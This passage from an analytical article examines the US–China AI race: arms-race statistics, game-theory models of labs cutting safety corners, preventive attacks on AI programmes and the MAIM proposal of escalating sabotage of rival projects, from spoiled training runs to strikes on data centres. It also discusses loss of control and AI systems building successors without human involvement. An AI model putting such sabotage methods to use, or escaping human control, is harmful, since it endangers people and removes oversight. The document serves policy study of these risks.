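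AI may be easier to misjudge than missiles. The AI expert Missy Cummings points out that a state can fake progress fairly easily and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that doesn't work. But anyone can test a public model. Published comparisons of American and Chinese models differ by some months in their estimates of the gap, but they rule out an error as large as the missile gap for the models they cover. Fears of a new gap would be hardest to disprove for secret military systems and models that companies keep to themselves, which these comparisons do not cover.

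### Whether talk created the race

Some critics argue that companies and officials created the AI race by talking about one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives examples from nearly a decade. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun a huge state project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill on AI safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the head of Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "must win the AI war".

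China's plans do not fit this picture well. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about using AI throughout the economy and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop AGI. The government also has not concentrated the country's computing power in one place, which a state-led effort to build AGI would probably require.

*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes a loop in which claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of the race. The paper compares how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek's model in 2025. DeepSeek had trained the model on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. Each side's reading of the model's success gave the other government more reason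 to compete. American officials took the success as a sign that the controls leaked and needed tightening, while Chinese state media took it as a sign that the controls had failed and that China should rely on itself.

Critics sometimes claim more than this evidence supports. It shows that companies profit from talk of a race and that such talk can intensify a rivalry, but not that the rivalry would disappear if the talk stopped. American planners have used AI to choose targets in a war, the United States restricts chip sales to China, and China announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, while warning against false races, also calls China's government and Russia real threats. Transformer's case is strongest against the idea that both countries are sprinting towards AGI because whoever gets there first will dominate the other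 for good. China could reject that idea and still compete hard over weapons, factories and exports.

### Whether arms races lead to war

Researchers have tried to settle whether arms races lead to war by counting past disputes. *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979), the source of the spending test for an arms race, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Wallace fitted curves to each state's military spending to see how fast it was growing before the dispute, then checked which disputes became wars. Of the disputes with an arms race, 82 per cent ended in war, compared with 4 per cent of the rest.

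Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to reproduce this result for disputes between 1816 and 1970 and could not. Wallace's index could register an arms race even when only one side was arming. Wallace also split each world war into many separate disputes between pairs of states, so two wars supplied most of the evidence for a link. With a different index and list of disputes, Diehl found a gap small enough to be due to chance.

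In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) then combined the competing measures and lists of disputes. The link between arms races and war was positive and statistically significant in every combination, though much weaker than Wallace had reported. The table uses one of these combinations. If there were no link, a gap as large as the one it shows would arise by chance about three times in 10,000.

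| Study | Disputes | War after an arms race | War without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

In Sample's figures, a dispute was about three times as likely to become a war if an arms race came before it. But nearly three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them.

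A correlation like this doesn't prove that the arms caused the wars. Leaders may arm because they expect a war, and a quarrel over territory can produce both an arms race and a war. In their reply to Sample, *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) said researchers still had to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. These counts also begin once a dispute has broken out, so they miss any dispute that strong armies prevented. *From Arming to Fighting?* looks at that earlier stage, though only for one pair of neighbours, Greece and the Ottoman Empire (later Turkey). It found no significant association between mutual build-ups and the start of military disputes, but it did find one for the combination of rivalry, territorial claims and alliances.

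*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), a much larger study, points towards deterrence. It compared military spending and armed conflict in 161 countries over 75 years and found no significant rise in conflict in the first few years after a country increased its spending. Ten years after a 12 per cent increase, conflict was about 2 per cent less likely than average. This is a tiny reduction, from 26 per cent of the years studied to about 25.5 per cent. States that expect a war tend to arm beforehand, which should make military spending look more dangerous than it is. The lack of a short-term rise is therefore fairly strong evidence that spending does not quickly provoke conflict.

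But most of the conflicts in this study were civil wars, which accounted for the long-term decline. In the country-by-country figures, spending had no discernible effect on wars between states. For pairs of countries, the researchers found a decline only when they also counted indirect conflict, such as support for the other country's enemies, and that analysis covered just 61 conflicts. The same increase in spending went with 3.6 per cent less conflict in democracies but 0.84 per cent more in autocracies. Great powers have hardly ever fought each other directly since 1948, when the data begin, so the study has few cases that resemble a war between the United States and China.

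## Why rivals may cut corners on safety

An AI race could cause a disaster without causing a war. A developer in a hurry may test a system too little or release it before anyone knows how to control it, and the harm may spread to other countries. Richardson's equations leave out the choice between speed and safety. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is better suited to it.

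### Three games

Suppose two states each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to race or to hold back and develop AI more slowly and carefully. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). State 1's ranking comes first in each cell.

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the other state does:

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
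| State 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State 1 races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

State 1 gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever State 2 does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if State 2 holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if State 2 races. The same is true for State 2, so both race and get 2, although both would have gotten 3 by holding back. AI fits this game if winning is worth the danger of a hastily built system, and if falling behind is worse than a race in which both sides are hasty.

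The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag together unless one of them leaves to chase a hare:

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| State 1 races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each state now wants to do what the other does. Mutual restraint is stable because neither gains by breaking it, but a mutual race is stable too. AI fits this pattern if a system built in haste is so dangerous that a state would not want to race even when its rival was holding back. A race could still start if one side feared that the other had begun.

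Chicken takes its name from drivers who speed towards each other to see who swerves:

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| State 1 races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In a game of chicken, each state wants to race only if the other holds back. The AI race fits this model if two hasty programmes are so much more dangerous than one that a state would rather lose than race too. Each side then gains by convincing the other that it will never hold back, but if both are convinced too late to change course, they end up in the race that both most wanted to avoid.

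### Which game fits AI

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, work out where the prisoner's dilemma ends. In their model one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. The winner gets A and the other country gets a smaller benefit, B. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. A country that holds back against a racing rival wins with a lower probability, x. If either races, both pay a cost c, which stands for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

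(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by racing alone, which is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. If c is larger than this gain, the game is a stag hunt.

Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, which makes the left side 2. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| Outcome | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 1 for one racer, 4 for two |
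|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| It holds back alone | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Both race | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |

The last column goes beyond the RAND model, in which the danger is the same whether one country races or both do. A game of chicken can't arise in that model, because a country whose rival is already racing adds no danger by joining in.

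An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses a simpler test. It assumes that nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. If disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt when the probability of disaster passes 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 50 per cent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is 9 times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The formula leaves out how bad losing would be, because a state tempted to break a pause is comparing a race it would win with no race at all. A reader replied that individual leaders might value winning very highly, for example because they expect superintelligence to extend their own lives.

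Katzke and Futerman (2024) also favour the stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that belief in a decisive military advantage might persuade the United States to race, but also implies that racing is extremely dangerous because it raises the risks of great-power war and loss of control.

States can also decide more than once whether to race. In a repeated version of the RAND game, AGI may arrive in any round, and each state can threaten to race permanently if the other races. This threat can deter both from racing while AGI seems distant, provided that both are better off in the meantime under mutual restraint than in a mutual race and that each can verify whether the other is racing. The threat weakens as AGI approaches, because a state that wins in the next round will never face the punishment.

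### A race in which safety costs speed

The three games allow only two choices. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team decide how careful to be. Their model, which appeared in a journal in 2016, has these rules:

- Each team has a capability, a number drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
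- A team's score is its capability minus s, so safety costs speed. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The enmity, e, runs from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

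Suppose that there are two teams and both know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the follower must set its own safety below s − Δ. It would then win, but with an expected payoff of less than s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses as much safety as it can have without inviting the follower to overtake, which is s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and his co-authors reach the same formula.

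With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 if e = 1, so the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. If e = 0.5, it chooses 0.4 and the risk is 60 per cent. If e = 0.2, it chooses complete safety. When e = 0.5, the follower can beat the leader only by setting its own safety level below 0.2, which gives it an expected payoff of less than 0.2. It does better by letting the leader win, because its expected payoff is then half of 0.4, or 0.2.

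| Leader's lead | Risk if e = 1 | Risk if e = 0.5 | Risk if e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The leading team causes the disaster, and it takes the risk only because a rival is close behind. The top row is too extreme to be realistic because it is based on a rule that the higher score always wins, so the slightest cut in safety decides an even race. Luck also affects real projects, which makes a small cut less tempting.

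*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a way to reduce enmity, in which each company promises to give away part of any enormous profit. If the winner gives half to causes that every company values as much as its own profits, effective enmity falls by half. With a lead of 0.2 and an initial enmity of e = 1, the risk then drops from 80 to 60 per cent. States would find such a promise harder to make, since much of what they hope to win is power over each other.

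Extra competitors usually increase the danger. If μ = 2, e = 1 and everyone knows everyone's capability, the average risk is 42 per cent with two teams and 67 per cent with five, because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more companies, more of it goes into speed. Above a certain number of companies, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A race between two countries with several leading developers each may therefore be more dangerous than a race between two teams.

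### Why knowing more can raise the risk

In the Armstrong model the teams are safest when none of them knows any capability, even its own. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the paper's formulas give these average risks:

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has little to gain from cutting corners. If it lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005. But it also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel, so it stays at complete safety. Once both teams know the capabilities, they cut their precautions if they are close, because they know a small cut would decide the race. Teams that are far apart stay completely safe, as they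 were before, so nothing offsets the added risk from close races.

The result does not always hold. When μ and e are both low, the teams are safer if they know both capabilities than if each knows only its own. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states instead of companies, finds that information about rivals has two opposing effects. One is that states far apart in capability compete less once they know how large the gap is.

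Secrecy also looks worse when rivals can respond to each other. The teams in the Armstrong model choose once, but the two companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed at any time. Each may agree to go slowly because the other would otherwise speed up. If a company can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. The United States and China can each see only some of the other's progress, since they can compare public models but not the ones that companies keep to themselves.

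A safety warning can reveal a laboratory's capabilities to its rivals. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, defenders could start repairs, but competitors also learned what Anthropic could build. Ding (2026) models this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* and finds that a warning can push a rival to speed up, and that the most advanced laboratories keep quiet more often because they have the most to lose. Voluntary warnings still reduce the overall risk if a laboratory's only reward is a smaller chance of an accident that would hurt it as well. Such a laboratory would accept the competitive disadvantage only if the repairs reduced risk more than the rival's haste increased it. Ding adds that public records don't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

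### Players who copy and react

Governments and companies may simply imitate rivals who seem to be winning, and evolutionary models start from this idea. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a model in which some players always act safely, some never do, and some begin safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Unsafe players move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common over time.

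Suppose that a large prize is close and that unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast. The outcome then depends on the probability of a setback:

- Below 33 per cent, everyone is better off if all act unsafely, and unsafe behaviour spreads.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, everyone is better off if all act safely, but unsafe behaviour still spreads.
- Above 78 per cent, safe behaviour spreads by itself.

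Regulation helps only when p, the probability that an unsafe player loses its gains, lies between two limits. If everyone cuts corners, they all move 1.5 times as fast but keep their gains with probability 1 − p, so they are worse off than if everyone had stayed safe once 1.5(1 − p) is less than 1. This puts the lower limit at 1 − 1/1.5, or about 0.33. The upper limit is 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 0.78, which is higher because an unsafe player also takes the whole prize from a safe one. If the prize is far away, the smaller gains along the way matter more and safe players do better.

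A one-in-three chance of disaster would be far too high for humanity to accept. The model's limit is that high because the players can lose no more in a setback than they have gained in the race.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a similar game in pairs. Unsafe choices moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and raised the chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had planned to test whether people were more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and found no significant difference. The players' taste for risk did not predict their choices. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the other player having just made one. The effect of falling behind, which the title emphasises, was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another.

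The researchers chose the analyses behind these results after the planned ones failed, and the players were not governments. The rules may also encourage recklessness. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), where AI models play a race with the same step sizes, before any setback two unsafe players each earn 2.0 a round, compared with 1.0 each for two safe players.

### When a moratorium could serve both sides

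In Armstrong's model, a disaster wipes out the benefit of winning but does a team no further harm. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the benefit of winning, and finds that a moratorium on superintelligence can then be in each state's own interest.

In a simple model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W = 1. In a catastrophe, both sides lose C, which can be greater than 1. The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability and on σ, a measure of technological uncertainty. A state improves its odds by racing while its rival pauses. If the states are equally capable, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, doing so raises its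 chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ W/r × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1

and prefers to pause even if its rival races if

C ≥ (1 − r)W/r × (e^(r/σ) − 1) × q − 1

Here r is the risk from racing, q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. For equally capable states the formulas give:

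| Assumptions | A mutual pause is stable from C = | Each pauses regardless from C = |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, risk 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Lower risk (5%) | 2.9 | 5.2 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where each would pause only if the other did. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* uses the term "suicide region" for a situation like the one below 1.6, in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but fear the other's success more.

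When states are unequal, the weaker one is less willing to pause. With a capability gap of 0.2, the front-runner would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. Once C passes about 1.4, the front-runner pauses whatever its rival does, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.6, because it has a better chance of winning against a cautious leader. By contrast, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of risky technology races, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.

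The thresholds depend heavily on what a pause means. In this model, one state still wins safely when both pause, so the two lose nothing on average by agreeing to a moratorium. If a moratorium instead left nobody with superintelligence, and each state valued that outcome no more than a safe loss, which the model values at zero, C would have to reach 5.7 before a mutual pause was stable. The 15 per cent figure is also only a rough estimate. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, in which the median forecast for human extinction is often around 5 per cent but the estimates for all very bad outcomes are much higher.

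### Whether safety costs speed

Most of these models assume that more careful developers are slower. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) offers a reason to expect this. Machines can do more and more work cheaply, but people have limited time to check it. Checking therefore delays releases, and companies under competitive pressure have a reason to deploy systems that nobody has properly checked.

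Some safety work makes products better. Developers devised ways to train models on human feedback partly as safety research, and the same methods made chatbots useful. As Abraham and colleagues point out, haste can also backfire if small accidents turn the public against AI and slow the country that caused them. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that companies may even wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's mistakes.

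The argument that rivals may cut corners on safety is therefore strongest for precautions that only delay a release, such as months of testing, and for a complete pause. It is weakest for work that makes a model do what its user wants, because a customer or an army would pay for that anyway.

### Whether both sides would suffer

A catastrophe that killed everyone would hurt both sides, and so would an AI that nobody could control, but the harm from other failures would be shared less evenly. If a targeting system built in a hurry picks the wrong building, the people inside suffer much more than the state that built the system, so that state has less reason to be careful than the models of shared disaster imply. If a failure mainly harms the developer, as when an army's own drones stop working, the developer has good reason to test its systems even in a race.

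A developer that would itself be harmed by a disaster can also care too little about it. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model lose all future profits in a disaster but ignore everyone else's losses. Suppose that profits grow by 20 per cent a year if both companies race ahead of safety research and by 10 per cent if both keep pace with it, and that racing brings a constant yearly risk of disaster. Going slowly is then better for both companies only if the risk is above 10 per cent a year, and few people would let a company take a risk that high with their lives.

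### What governments believe

In the moratorium model, the key factor is how bad governments think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are growing more concerned. They cite the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries warned of catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and the government safety institutes that followed. American policy has since moved the other way. Arbel and Tokson recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that President Trump cancelled basic safety reporting rules for AI companies soon after taking office in 2025, and that the White House later published an action plan called "Winning the Race".

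The signs in 2026 were mixed. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Anthropic's chief executive called in September for slower development at the frontier, the heads of other American AI companies supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter in favour of an international effort. Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, and the two governments have agreed on a channel for discussing AI risks. But a channel demands little of either government, and neither has slowed its own developers to match the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a risk of more than 10 per cent of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

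One government's worry about AI would not be enough to prevent a race. The RAND model assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards. If Washington saw AI as a stag hunt while Beijing saw it as a prisoner's dilemma, Beijing would race, and Washington's best reply would be to race too. Both would also race if each feared a catastrophe but doubted that the other did.

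## How an AI race could lead to war

An AI race could lead to war in two main ways. A state may attack because it fears that a rival's lead will leave it permanently weaker. Or armed forces may hand so many decisions to machines that a small clash grows into a war before any leader can stop it.

### The case for attacking early

In a preventive attack, a state strikes now because it expects to be weaker later. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building a bomb. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. A preventive attack on a rival's AI programme could target data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models or the people who build them. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist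 Karl Mueller lists possible methods, from missiles and cyberattacks to assassination.

The argument for attacking has five steps:

- Advanced AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the owner could impose its will on all rivals.
- The lead would last.
- The state that is behind can see the breakthrough coming.
- No promise by the leader to use its power gently is credible.
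- The state that is behind therefore does better to attack before the breakthrough.

A simple inequality shows how these steps fit together. Suppose the laggard believes with probability p that its rival is about to gain such an advantage, which would cost the laggard L. An attack would prevent this with probability s and would cost K, including the risk of retaliation and a wider war. Attacking makes sense if

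p × s × L > K

If p and s are both 0.5 and L is 100, an attack is worthwhile when K is below 25. The left side shrinks if the lead would be small or brief, if the leader can bind itself not to exploit it, or if the attack would probably fail. But a government that considers defeat ten times as bad, with L at 1,000, would have the same threshold for K even if it put p at only 0.05.

The state leading the race may also have a motive to attack. Burdette and Demelash point out in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that states might fight to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to others. A state that already had AGI could attack rival projects to keep its monopoly.

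### Whether AI would be decisive

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that superhuman AI scientists could invent new weapons faster than any rival could respond, and might make nuclear deterrence useless. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that nuclear deterrence would fail, because a nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make invading it too dangerous.

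A state with AGI could escape this threat only by destroying all the enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stopping nearly all of them from arriving. If the enemy has 100 weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all 100 is only 37 per cent, assuming the failures are independent. At 99.9 per cent per weapon it rises to 90 per cent, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing a city. The attacker could not test the plan beforehand, so it would not know which figure was right.

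The defender can also adapt by adding decoys, keeping bombers in the air, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks or hiding submarines in large inland lakes. Against a near-perfect missile shield, it could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

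Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the dispute can win even if its army is weaker, so a military advantage from AGI would not settle the result.

This is a strong argument against the idea that AGI would let one great power conquer another, but it is weaker when a country has more limited goals. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he thinks the idea fanciful. Even a modest improvement in the ability to strike first could make a crisis more dangerous, because each side would worry that the other was about to attack.

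Economic and military power would also take time to build. *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and weapons, and might fail. Mueller expects armed forces to need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely. However, he stresses that leaders act on what they believe. Fearon's reasons for doubting that an American AI could soon disarm China would help prevent war only if Beijing found them convincing.

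### Whether a lead would last

So far, no lead in AI has lasted long, since Chinese and open-weight models have usually caught up with the leaders within months. A state that can expect to have most of its rival's capabilities within a year gains little from a war to stop the rival from developing them. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, critics whom Hendrycks and Khoja reply to, cite the small gap between the United States and China to question whether either could pull far ahead.

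Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the gap could widen suddenly if AI systems took over AI research. They call this an "intelligence recursion", in which each AI system designs a better successor with almost no human involvement. Sam Altman has raised the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, the American lead over China, which Epoch AI estimates at seven months on average, would equal 70 months of progress at the old pace, or nearly six years. The follower might still reach the same point seven months later, but the leader might already have used its advantage by then.

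The record of open-weight models cannot settle this dispute, because it covers only models that companies chose to release. A company that kept its best systems for its own research would give followers less to copy. But a lead of a few months is too short to build new ships or retrain an army. It would matter most in cyber operations, where a state can use a new capability almost at once. According to UK AISI's tests, followers are catching up faster in cyber capabilities than before.

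### Whether the laggard would know

A state can attack before its rival builds superintelligence only if it knows how close the rival is. Satellites can find large data centres, and trade records help estimate how many chips a country has, but neither can show whether it has found a better algorithm. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites DeepSeek's January 2025 model, which surprised senior officials in Washington even though American intelligence had followed Chinese AI for years.

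Poor information can cause a war as well as prevent one. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is close to a breakthrough, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90 per cent of real cases and 10 per cent of harmless ones. Only about a third of alarms would be genuine, because harmless cases are much more common. A government that treated every alarm as real could bomb a data centre intended only for a consumer chatbot. Its rival, expecting such a mistake, might strike first.

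The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the collection that this period of uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself, and that a faster, more open race could be safer because it would end sooner. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, replies in the same collection that haste makes accidents and misuse more likely. Kreps's proposal also depends on the race being both fast and open, but racing states have good reasons for secrecy.

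### Promises, theft and existing quarrels

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a US promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not be enough alone to make Russia feel safe. Once the leader had overwhelming power, nobody could punish it for breaking its word. Scholars of war call this a commitment problem.

If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country that is behind in the race has less need to trust the leader, because its own weapons still protect it. The leader can also make concessions in advance, such as sharing technology or admitting inspectors. Mueller lists this kind of reassurance as one of three ways to avert a preventive attack, along with protecting the targets and threatening retaliation.

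A country that is behind in the race also has less drastic options than war, such as theft. China might let American companies do the expensive work, then steal the results and try to make better use of them. Mueller notes that an attack could spoil such a plan. CNAS, an American think tank, likewise advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first.

The same report from CNAS, an influential think tank, recommends a planning exercise on how Washington might keep China from reaching AGI, and at what point it would act. Officials would study strikes on Chinese data centres as an extreme option, alongside diplomacy and espionage. A machine-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), overstates this by calling it a proposal for strikes.

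On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Iranian state media said Iran targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, not trying to slow AI research, but the attack showed how vulnerable data centres are.

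A great power is more likely to attack AI facilities during a war over something else than to start a war over AI alone. The AI race could still help cause such a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into fighting.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states use the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang co-founded Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that helped restrain the superpowers in the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response after an attack, whereas under MAIM a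 state would disrupt a rival's project before it could produce superintelligence.

The main red line would be an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems without human help. A state that saw its rival approaching this line would start with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. If that failed, it would move on to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival another chance to stop. To make mistakes less likely, states would explain their red lines to each other, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

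Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because frontier data centres are huge and give off too much heat to build underground easily. They also point to poor security at AI laboratories and a fragile supply of chips.

Critics have attacked almost every part of the plan:

- The red line is hard to see. A model that is better at programming is also better at AI research, so ordinary progress approaches the line without anyone deciding to cross it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, adds that a recursion might outrun any response.
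- Sabotage may only cause delay. MIRI notes that developers can restart a training run from a saved copy, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached.
- The threat may not deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state that gives up its project loses it for certain, while a state that continues loses it only if the sabotage works. The threat has to include some further harm to make stopping the better choice, and further harm brings the two sides closer to war.
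- A victim may not know who attacked it. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts the parallel with nuclear deterrence partly for this reason.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM, since intelligence agencies will spy on rival projects and prepare to disrupt them anyway. Rules and warnings would at least make the result more predictable. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to act. They also say sabotage can work even if nobody can trace it.

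The last reply conflicts with their aim of using early sabotage to warn the rival that it has gone too far, because an anonymous attack is a poor warning. Their comparison with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme is not very reassuring either. Five months after they made the comparison, the United States was at war with Iran, which has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Analysts also disagree about how well to protect data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid heavy protection, because a rival that could no longer sabotage a project might choose war instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the whole AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less. Lower chances of success make an attack less attractive, but a state that sees its rival fortifying may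 strike before the work is finished. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience, together with mutual restraint and assurances, over threats of preventive war.

MIRI asks why states are not already threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. One likely reason is that few governments yet believe a rival is close to a decisive advantage. If so, MAIM has not really been tested, and governments might have to work out its rules during a crisis.

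### Why racing could defeat its own purpose

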